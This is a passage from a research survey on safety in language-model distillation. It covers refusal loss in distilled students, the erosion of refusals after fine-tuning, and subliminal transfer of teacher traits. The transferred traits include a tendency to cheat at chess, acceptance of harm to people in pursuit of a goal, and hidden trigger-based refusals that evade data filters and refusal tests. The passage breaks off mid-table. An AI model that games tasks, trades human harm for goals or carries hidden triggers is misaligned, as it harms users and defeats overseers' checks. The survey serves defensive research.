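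Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested the students on a Chinese safety benchmark and compared them with the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama, which are finished chat models. The table gives percentages of answers to risky questions, averaged over the six models in each group. The R1 row is calculated from the paper's averages with and without that model.

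| | Refused | Responsible guidance | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct models | 60.7 | 55.6 | 5.6 |
| Distilled students | 59.4 | 50.7 | 3.1 |
| R1 (teacher) | 67.6 | 67.2 | 0.7 |
| Students after extra safety training | 66.9 | 65.9 | 1.6 |

The students refused less often than R1 and gave harmful answers more often. Compared with the Instruct models, they refused slightly less often but also gave fewer harmful answers. Nearly nine tenths of that reduction comes from two small mathematics models that started with unusually high rates. The Instruct models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave no harmful answers, while the matching students gave them to 1.3% and 0.9% of questions. These percentages fit a test of 463 questions, which would make the increases six and four answers.

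A second test measured how well the models recognised risky content in multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.0%. On questions about discrimination, accuracy fell for all six models, by as much as 25 points for the 7-billion-parameter student. An average over all kinds of harm can hide a loss this large in one of them.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues treat the Instruct versions as the students' starting models and conclude that distillation harmed safety. But according to DeepSeek's model cards, every student except the 70-billion-parameter one started from the plain pre-trained version. For the other five, the study therefore compares a distilled model with a same-size model that had ordinary chat and safety training. On that reading the students did fairly well, because training on DeepSeek's examples made pre-trained models refuse nearly as often as the original developers'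 full training had.

Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, ran 1,260 automatically generated tests on the 70-billion-parameter student and found 12% of its answers unsafe, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The comparison is useful for choosing between the two products, but the gap can't be attributed to distillation because o3-mini is neither the student's teacher nor its starting model.

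### Training on refusals in ten languages

Training a student on its teacher's refusals may not be enough to make it safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this approach in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained adapters for three chat models on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful requests, also in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data. GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and invalid (garbled or irrelevant).

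The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The teacher's rate was 3.1%. The last column is for students trained only on o1-mini's simple refusals.

| Student | Before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on the full set of replies raised the rate of unsafe answers for all three students, by 16.6 points for Gemma. The increases for Gemma and Qwen were consistent across runs with different random seeds, while Llama's was too small to distinguish from chance. Llama did give fewer safe answers, but invalid ones replaced them. Gemma's rate rose by 14 points in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and by 18 in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have less training text. Training all of Gemma's weights instead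 of an adapter gave nearly the same result. Larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by between 1 and 8 points.

The researchers attribute the damage to the more elaborate replies. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as borderline. The borderline replies were safe but engaged with the subject, for example by discussing controversial history or working through a role-play. They require fine judgement about how far to go, and a small student may learn from them mainly to engage. Training on the simple refusals alone reversed the damage for Llama and Qwen and roughly halved it for Gemma.

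That filter removed more than the borderline replies, because about a tenth of the answers fell into neither class. It also cut the training data by over 40%, so part of the benefit may come from training less. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the explanation. It used prompts from the same collection, with answers from GPT-4o, which was instructed to refuse politely and explain why. On the same test, Llama 3's failure rate fell from 21.2% to 8.5%, and Qwen3's from 21.7% to 17.1%. The two experiments also differ in their languages and training settings, but plain refusals seem much safer to train on than nuanced ones.

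Filtering did not protect other abilities. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Llama's score fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all replies and to 61.5% after training on simple refusals. Qwen's score fell from 92.1% to 87.5% and 87.7%, respectively, and Gemma's from 60.6% to 53.0% and 55.3%. The training data contained no mathematics, so training did nothing to maintain that skill. When Zhang, Lei and colleagues gave the DeepSeek students extra safety training, they mixed worked reasoning into their 50,000 examples. The largest loss on a mathematics test was 3.1 points, and some students improved.

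### Whether refusals survive the next round of training

Users often fine-tune open-weight models, so a student that refuses reliably on release may not do so for long. Shang and colleagues tested this with an unusual teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM. Its developers had built safety into pre-training by rephrasing moderately unsafe documents with more context and turning very unsafe ones into refusal dialogues or educational articles.

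The students began as SmolLM2, a conventionally pre-trained model of the same size and design as SafeLM. The on-policy student continued prompts from SafeLM's safety data and learned from SafeLM's probabilities for those continuations. It also trained on ordinary chat and safety examples. The off-policy student learned from text written by SafeLM instead. A third student learned on-policy from a teacher that had received safety training only after pre-training. The baseline trained on the same chat and safety examples without a teacher.

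The researchers then fine-tuned every model for one pass on GSM8K, which contains nothing harmful. The table shows the average attack success rate over four sets of harmful requests and the average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| On-policy, teacher made safe after pre-training | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
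| Off-policy, teacher made safe in pre-training | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| On-policy, teacher made safe in pre-training | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SafeLM with the same safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |

Before fine-tuning, all of these models looked safe, and the off-policy student was about as safe as the best. One pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics raised attack success above 14% for every student except the one trained on-policy with the SafeLM teacher. Shang and colleagues explain this by the usual weakness of off-policy training, which is that the student never learns to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. Their measurements fit this, since the on-policy student gave harmful words a much lower probability where SmolLM2 would have written them.

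SafeLM itself stayed the safest, but it scored only 26.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model this weak may fail to give a usable harmful answer, which would lower its attack success rate even without refusals. The on-policy student is better evidence because it kept its general ability.

The method also helped students from another model family, though less. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters went from 1.7% to 11.6% after fine-tuning, while the same model with ordinary safety training went from 0.6% to 18.7%. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.4% to 11.9% and 0.5% to 16.7%. Nearly all of the distilled model's advantage at 8 billion parameters comes from one of the four tests, which probably has only 50 requests because its scores move in steps of two points. On another test, the distilled model did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The two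 families use different tokenizers, so careful matching between them was essential. Simply pairing tokens by position left the smaller Llama student at 23.6%, worse than with no teacher.

Someone who sets out to remove the refusals can still do so. When the team replaced 10% of the mathematics data with harmful examples, the 1.7-billion-parameter student answered 51% of the harmful requests in a separate test, compared with 57% for the ordinary model. At 20% and above, the two models answered about the same share.

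### Repair by self-distillation

A model that refuses harmful requests well in English often fails to refuse them in languages with little training text, but it can serve as its own teacher. Qin and colleagues did this without writing or buying sample refusals. They gave the student a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also got the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. In the on-policy version, the loss gave extra weight to tokens where the teacher was confident and the student's prediction differed.

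Training used only English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Llama 3's average failure rate across ten languages fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Llama 3's scores on multilingual knowledge and mathematics tests stayed the same or rose slightly. Qwen3's failure rate fell from 21.7% to 10.0%, and most of its remaining failures were garbled answers in Swahili. The method depends on strong safeguards in the model's best language, so it cannot restore refusals in a student that has lost them in English too.

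The results depend heavily on what the teacher sees. When Qin and colleagues showed the teacher a ready-made refusal in place of the English request and the instruction, Llama's knowledge score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%, and it still failed on 11.6% of harmful requests. Qwen's general scores did not suffer. They suspect that the teacher's probabilities leaked the refusal, so the student learned a shortcut instead of learning to judge requests.

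Other teams have used on-policy self-distillation to restore safety with less damage to reasoning. According to Shang and colleagues, the teacher is the student itself with a safety prompt, a written set of principles or an adjustment to its internal activations. Having the teacher score the student's own text reduces the loss of ability that safety training usually causes, and scoring only the tokens that decide whether an answer is safe reduces it further. The student cannot become safer than the prompted copy that teaches it.

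These repairs may also make models refuse harmless requests, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Qin and colleagues' general tests would expose such a model, but they consist of exam questions and mathematics problems. A model could answer all of those and still refuse to help a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing a crime scene. The low attack success rates therefore don't show whether a repaired model still answers harmless requests, which a developer also needs to know before using one of these methods.

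### A test procedure

The following test would catch most of the problems described above.

1. **Choose the models.** Test the student, its teacher, its starting model and a same-size model with ordinary safety training. If possible, add the starting model fine-tuned on the same prompts without the teacher, since Budathoki and colleagues found that this alone can cause much of the damage.
2. **Use the same prompts and settings for all of them.** The set should cover several kinds of harm, with each request in plain and reworded form. Turn off external filters, or test with and without them. For open-weight models, repeat the test without the chat markers.
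3. **Test several languages.** Include at least one that was absent from the distillation data and one in which the student is weak.
4. **Add harmless look-alikes.** These are legitimate requests that share a subject or vocabulary with the harmful ones. Use about as many of them, in the same languages, and always report the two error rates together.
5. **Sort the answers into four groups:** refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and unusable ones. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.7% in the study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues and 21.7% in the one by Qin and colleagues, on the same set of requests. Most of the difference probably arises because only Qin's team counted garbled answers as failures. If a student becomes more fluent in a weak language, its harmful answers can increase simply because its garbled ones decrease.
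6. **Check the judge.** Have people label a sample in each language. In one such check of 300 answers, GPT-4o called 150 unsafe and the human judges 136.
7. **Repeat everything after light fine-tuning.** Give each model one pass over the same small, harmless dataset, and report the rates before and after. This matters most for models with open weights and for students that clients will train further in a federated run.

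The number of requests limits what the test can detect. With 300 requests, rates of 5% and 8% differ by about one and a half standard errors, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. Training the student several times with different random seeds shows how much its refusals vary from run to run; testing one trained student on more requests would not show this.

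## Unwanted traits that pass from teacher to student

A student model may fail to learn its teacher's refusals but still pick up unintended traits from it, sometimes through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the original model, on a filtered set of these sequences. According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), the student named the owl its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% without the training.

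Harmful traits passed in the same way. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that gave harmful answers began to give them too, including calls to violence. This happened even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that code and written-out reasoning can also carry a trait.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more complicated traits can also pass to students. They took a teacher inclined to cheat in a computer chess game and trained students to match its probabilities on number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without this inclination.

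### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

The theoretical argument starts from shared weights. Suppose teacher and student both begin with the weights θ₀, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by δ. Let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any given prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with learning rate γ, its weights change by

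Δθ = γ JᵀJδ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δθ = γ ‖Jδ‖²

A square is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or stays where it is if the outputs don't differ. The argument works for prompts on any subject.

In a made-up example, training the teacher to express a love of owls raises its first weight by 0.2 and its second by 0.1. On a number prompt, the output rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and falls by 0.5 per unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.15 higher than the student's. With γ = 1, the student's first weight rises by 0.15 and its second falls by 0.075. The second weight moves in the wrong direction, but the step as a whole still moves the student towards the teacher. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step could just as well lead away from the trait.

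*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small demonstration by Cloud and colleagues. Their teacher network recognised handwritten digits and also had extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights learned to recognise digits, even though it trained only on random noise and copied only the extra outputs.

The proof covers only a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may lose the alignment once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) repeated the digit experiment with 100 random seeds and attributes the transfer to an alignment that lasts over many steps.

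Researchers still disagree about the conditions under which traits pass between language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with either full-weight training or plain gradient descent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) then found transfer under both conditions in a model with 160 million parameters. Developers therefore can't rely on these training settings to prevent it.

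To find what carries the signal, Tang and colleagues also replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect survived, and in OLMo models 5–36% did. A filter that inspects sequences one at a time cannot catch a signal carried by these frequencies, because no single sequence needs to look odd.

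### Students from another model family

Cloud and colleagues found that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern with a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as before training, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on that task.

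Other experiments found weak transfer between different models instead of none. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent.

Tang and colleagues compared thousands of students. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference than any control student, and their median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models shared their initial weights but their pre-training data was in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. When one model was Pythia and the other was OLMo, they were 14% and 2.5 points. The effect therefore doesn't require shared weights,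 but it is much stronger with them.

A smaller student cannot have the same weights as its teacher because its matrices are different sizes. The strongest form of subliminal learning is therefore a risk mainly when the teacher and student are the same size. This includes self-distillation and the merging of specialist models into one, both of which developers now use widely.

Using a teacher from a different model family gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the trait from that teacher than from one made from its own base model. This may be because a teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" a higher probability in many places, and the student copies that directly. When the researchers removed animal names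 from the loss, the effect shrank sharply, and between two Pythia models of different sizes it almost vanished in one direction.

### How much of a teacher's weakened safety reaches the student

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests passes from teacher to student. To create the teachers, they weakened refusals to five different degrees in two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. Each teacher answered harmless prompts drawn from a set of 1,000, and a fresh copy of the same chat model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts. They then gave every model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

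Their transfer ratio is

τ = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − unaltered teacher)

where each term is an attack success rate. A ratio of 0 means that none of the damage reached the student, and 1 means that all of it did. The table leaves out the mildest degree, at which the teachers had barely changed.

| Teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | τ | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | τ |
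|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Degree 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Degree 3 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Degree 4 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Degree 5 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed almost as safe as its control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, and then its safety fell abruptly. The Qwen student became steadily less safe. König and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's original safety training resists the signal up to a point.

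The threshold is approximate because each model was tested on only 100 requests. No Llama teacher fell between 45% and 94%, so the change could begin anywhere in that range. For Qwen, the rise from 6% to 12% could be chance, and the first clear increase comes at degree 3. The difference between the two models seems real. If Llama had passed on damage at Qwen's rate, its degree-3 student would have answered about 17% of the requests instead of 5%. The study didn't include teachers altered in some unrelated way, so part of the damage might come from altering a teacher in any way.

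### Choices between a goal and human harm

Teachers and students in the June study shared their weights, but *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) used students with different base models and more ordinary training data. The researchers made two variants of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both variants and the original answered science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the questions that every version answered correctly and trained a separate student on each version's answers. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

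The test, ManagerBench, puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| | Harm-accepting version | Original | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B teacher | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

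The gap between the two extreme students is 27.7 points for Qwen2.5 and 23.5 for Granite. The gap between their teachers is 31.4 points, so the students took on 88% and 75% of the difference. Those shares are higher than any reliable ratio in the June study, although neither student was a copy of its teacher. The two studies measure different behaviours, but the result is a strong reason not to treat a change of model family as a barrier. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and the Granite students trained by them hardly differed from one another.

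Ordinary refusal tests would not have revealed the problem. On HarmBench, the harm-accepting teacher answered 5.5% of harmful requests and the harm-avoiding teacher answered 5.0%. The students' refusals showed no consistent pattern.

Tang and Yen traced part of the signal to tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. These tokens make up about 2% of the answers, and many are ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the loss reduced the gap to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.5 for Granite, while leaving out the same number of random tokens did not meaningfully reduce it. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap for any student. The gap also appeared in on-policy distillation, at 7.4 and 9.1 points, even though those students trained only on their own text.

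Later safety training on pairs of better and worse answers improved harm avoidance but left a gap between students of the two kinds of teacher. Among the Qwen2.5 students, harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 39.3% for the one with the harm-accepting teacher, and from 45.6% to 52.1% for the one with the original teacher. On HarmBench, the student of the harm-accepting teacher then answered 4% of harmful requests and the other 7%, so a developer who looked only at refusals might have picked the less harm-avoidant student. Granite's gap in harm avoidance shrank more, from 16.6 points to 7.0. Another form of safety training, plain fine-tuning on example answers, instead cut harm avoidance below 8% for all four students.

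### Benchmark knowledge and hidden triggers

A teacher shows some traits in nearly everything it writes and others only in rare circumstances. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. Some of their teachers had trained on benchmark questions, while others refused every request that contained a hidden trigger and otherwise behaved normally. Students from the same model families, Qwen and Gemma, learned from 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 Dolly questions, either by imitating the teacher's text or by matching its probabilities. The table shows averages over four students, and the last row uses the trigger that transferred most strongly.

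| | Before | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Refusals when triggered | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

Mansurov and colleagues conclude that broad knowledge passes through every channel, including number sequences, while triggered behaviour passes mainly when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. A trigger that never appears in the prompts leaves almost no trace in the words the teacher chooses, but the teacher's probabilities contain more detail.

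The evidence that benchmark knowledge passes from teacher to student is mixed. On GPQA, the smallest Qwen student scored 29.8% after training on the benchmark teacher's numbers and 28.3% after training on a clean teacher's numbers, a difference of three questions. On ARC-Challenge, the scores were 56.3% and 47.4%. That gap is too large to be sampling error, but it comes from one training run. The Gemma students gained nothing on ARC-Challenge from training on numbers.

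Even the large gain may not reflect added knowledge. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the teacher learned an arbitrary formula whose answer was four whole numbers. A student trained on unrelated text from that teacher then gave four whole numbers every time, up from 0.1% of the time, but its answers were no better than guesses. The ARC student may likewise have learned something about how to answer multiple-choice questions.

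The finding on triggers also depends on the amount of data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for men's names. A student that imitated only the numbers reached 17.0% at its best, but it needed 4.5 million sequences and showed no sign of the behaviour before about 3.4 million. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000, so their result can't rule out that triggered behaviour passes through text in a large distillation run.

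### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation can also leave unwanted abilities behind. Unlearning is training that makes a model stop showing a particular ability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. It usually suppresses the ability without removing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a student can make the removal last longer. (Cloud is an author of this paper too.)

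The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove, and a second model on English alone. They then taught two students to match the English-only model's probabilities, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched it almost perfectly. When the researchers fine-tuned the students on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual model's weights recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. The same happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the abilities to remove.

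Developers rarely have an ideal teacher like the English-only model. When Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher, the fresh student still resisted relearning much better than its teacher did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model never trained on the unwanted material.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of compute, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model partway and repairing it by distillation:

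θ = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. Models that were damaged more resisted relearning better but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took.

The results were weaker on a real model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by about 5 points. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they used too little text to repair the model.

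### What decides whether a trait passes

The unlearning result is consistent with subliminal learning because the students start from different weights. The bilingual model's weights still contain Korean after unlearning suppresses it, so a student that starts from those weights has the language before distillation begins. A newly initialized student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which contain few signs of Korean after unlearning. It also lacks the shared weights that make faint signals in those outputs effective.

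Most distilled language models are not fresh in this sense. The DeepSeek students began as pre-trained Qwen and Llama models, so any hazardous knowledge in those models would have remained even if DeepSeek had carefully removed such knowledge from the teacher.

Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on how often the teacher shows it. The harm-accepting teacher's disposition affected its word choice across thousands of ordinary answers, which may explain why it reached students with different weights. A triggered refusal almost never appears in the teacher's text, so students picked it up mainly from the teacher's probabilities or from very large amounts of data. Using a fresh student does not protect against a trait that the teacher displays openly.

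### Checks before and after distillation

Inspecting the training data is not enough, since the answers in the *Imprinting* study were correct and harmless. Developers should also audit the teacher's decisions as well as its refusals and, where possible, find out how it was trained. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with almost equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on where the preference appeared in their training documents. The teacher's origin matters most for hidden behaviour, because no audit can try every possible trigger.

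A student from a different model family than the teacher is worth considering as protection against unwanted traits, especially when the training data are numbers or code. It gives much less protection when the data are ordinary prose or when the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, and matching is harder if the two models use different tokenizers. If the teacher's origin is doubtful, training the student only on the teacher's text, without its probabilities, lowers the risk from triggers, but the student learns less from each answer.

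The most informative check is to train a second student on the same prompts with the same settings but a clean teacher. For example, when the smallest Qwen student trained on number sequences, more than half of its GPQA gain also appeared with a clean teacher. With Dolly questions, the clean teacher produced no gain. The comparison roughly doubles the compute, and a developer may not have a clean version of the teacher. An earlier release or an unrelated teacher of similar ability is a weaker substitute, because the two students will then also differ in other ways.

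The developer should give both students the same later safety training and then test them again. The tests should cover the trait itself as well as refusals, because the Qwen2.5 student with the harm-accepting teacher looked slightly safer than its counterpart on HarmBench but still chose harm more often.

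## Whether confidence still matches accuracy

Distillation and federated training can also change how confident a model is in its answers, which accuracy scores don't measure. This matters especially for small models, because a common way to save compute is to let a small model answer the questions it is confident about and pass the rest to a larger one. If the small model is confident about everything, it passes nothing on, and its mistakes reach the user.

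### Token probabilities and stated confidence

On a multiple-choice question, a model might give the token "B" a probability of 0.9. If the prompt asks for a confidence score, the model might also write "Confidence: 0.9" after its answer. That score is generated text, and nothing in the model's design makes it match the probability of "B", so training can change one without changing the other.

Token probabilities are hard to interpret for long answers because a right answer can be worded in thousands of ways, and many paid services don't provide these probabilities. Stated confidence is available from any model that follows instructions. A developer can also generate several answers to the same question and count how often they agree, but this multiplies the compute per question.

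Three measures recur in this research. In the formulas below, c is the confidence in an answer, and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- Overconfidence gap = average c − share of right answers
- Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (n_g/n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|, where g runs over groups of answers with similar confidence
- Brier score = average of (c − r)²

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 are right. The overconfidence gap is 30 points. The ECE is also 30 points, because all the answers fall into one group. The Brier score is (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81)/100 = 0.33. If the model had stated 60% every time, the gap and the ECE would be zero and the Brier score 0.24.

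The gap between average confidence and accuracy can be zero even when confidence is poorly calibrated. If half the answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 30% confidence and 50% accuracy, the errors cancel in the average, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is 20 points.

### What the teacher's signal does to token probabilities

Logit distillation has an advantage for calibration because the student's loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's. Training on a well-calibrated teacher therefore moves the student towards good calibration, and this can work even when the student is much weaker. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.3 in another, equally common one. If the student cannot tell the two contexts apart, forward KL is lowest when it gives the token a probability of 0.6 in both, which is less informative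 than the teacher's probabilities but right on average.

Text written by the teacher should have the same effect if the developer samples it at temperature 1 and keeps all of it, but developers often do neither. Taking only the teacher's most likely token makes the student overconfident, as explained earlier, and filtering has a similar effect. If a teacher solves 60% of a certain type of problem and the developer discards the failures, every remaining example ends in a correct answer, so the training data gives the student no evidence that answers to such problems are often wrong.

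In the appendix to their scaling-law paper, Busbridge and colleagues measured the calibration of teachers and students on next-token prediction. Teachers of seven sizes had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.4–0.6%. A student with 198 million parameters that learned from the teachers' full probabilities was also well calibrated on real text, and longer training reduced its error. A student that learned only the teacher's most likely token was overconfident, and longer training made the overconfidence worse.

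The well-calibrated student still did not match its teacher exactly. It had most trouble where the teacher was most confident. A student can therefore know less than its teacher and still have confidence that fits its own lower accuracy. (The ECE here covers only the most likely token at each position, so it would miss errors in the probabilities of rarer ones.)

*Sparse Logit Sampling* shows that storing only the teacher's top tokens makes the student overconfident even when the developer doesn't rescale the stored probabilities. If the stored tokens hold a share s of the teacher's probability, the gradient for a stored token is s × q − p, where q is the student's probability for that token and p is the teacher's. The gradient reaches zero only when q = p/s, which is higher than the teacher's p because s is less than 1.

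The paper's larger experiment distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens. The student's ECE was 4.7% when it trained on the teacher's top 12 tokens, 1.8% with the top 50, and 0.2% with full probabilities. A model trained without a teacher had an ECE of 0.3%. The 12-token student still averaged 56.6 on benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for the model without a teacher, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks would have chosen the overconfident model. The 100 tokens that Lambert and Luccioni stored are probably enough, because in a smaller experiment with a 300-million-parameter student, the ECE fell from 10.6% with three tokens to 1.1% with 100.

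All these teachers started out well calibrated, as pre-trained models usually are on ordinary text, but chat models answering exam questions often aren't. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model into an 86-million-parameter classifier. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5%, but it was right 44.7% of the time, a gap of about 30 points. The student averaged 48% confidence and was right 26.6% of the time, a gap of 21 points. Much of the teacher's overconfidence seems to have passed to the student, although the student also trained on the correct answers. The experiment pairs a large teacher with a small student, but this student only picks an answer option and doesn't write text.

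*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns more generally that training a student to match its teacher's probabilities transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. The two views are compatible because soft probabilities preserve calibration when the teacher is well calibrated and the developer keeps the whole distribution, but either condition can fail in practice. A poorly calibrated teacher may also produce a less accurate student. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the calibration errors of 17 teachers and their students' accuracy, though not specifically for language models.

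### A teacher that has seen the answer

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang et al., Salesforce, April 2026) argues that self-distillation makes student models overconfident because the teacher has information that the students don't.

Let μ(x) be the probability that the student answers question x correctly by itself, and μ_T(x, z) the probability that the teacher does so when it also sees extra material z, such as a worked solution. A calibrated student should state μ(x) as its confidence.

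1. The student cannot work out μ_T(x, z) from the question alone. Its best estimate is the average over z. If z is a typical draw, this average equals μ(x), and the variation of μ_T around it remains as unavoidable error.
2. The extra material narrows down the plausible answers, so the teacher's probabilities are more concentrated than the student's ought to be.
3. The material is not a typical draw, because developers choose material that helps. The teacher's success rate is therefore higher on average than the student's.

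Suppose the student solves a question 40% of the time, and the teacher, which can see the solution, solves it 95% of the time. Training then pushes the student's stated confidence towards 95%, when it should be 40%.

On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL, which adds to the problem. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.999 in half the cases and 0.5 in the other half, and the student cannot tell which case it is in. The student minimises forward KL by predicting the average, 0.75, but minimises reverse KL by predicting the normalised geometric mean, 0.97. Under reverse KL, a few near-certain teacher predictions can therefore outweigh many doubtful ones.

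These arguments show that the training signal favours high confidence, but the gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't have to grow, because the same training also makes the student more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on tool use, where the model must choose the right software command. Each answer ended with a confidence between 0 and 1. The team used two existing self-distillation methods. SDFT gives the teacher a reference solution, and SDPO gives it a successful answer from the student's recent attempts. The table shows the overconfidence gap in percentage points, where a negative number means the model was underconfident. The last two columns show results for the team's remedy, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation).

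| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDPO | SDFT + CaOPD | SDPO + CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
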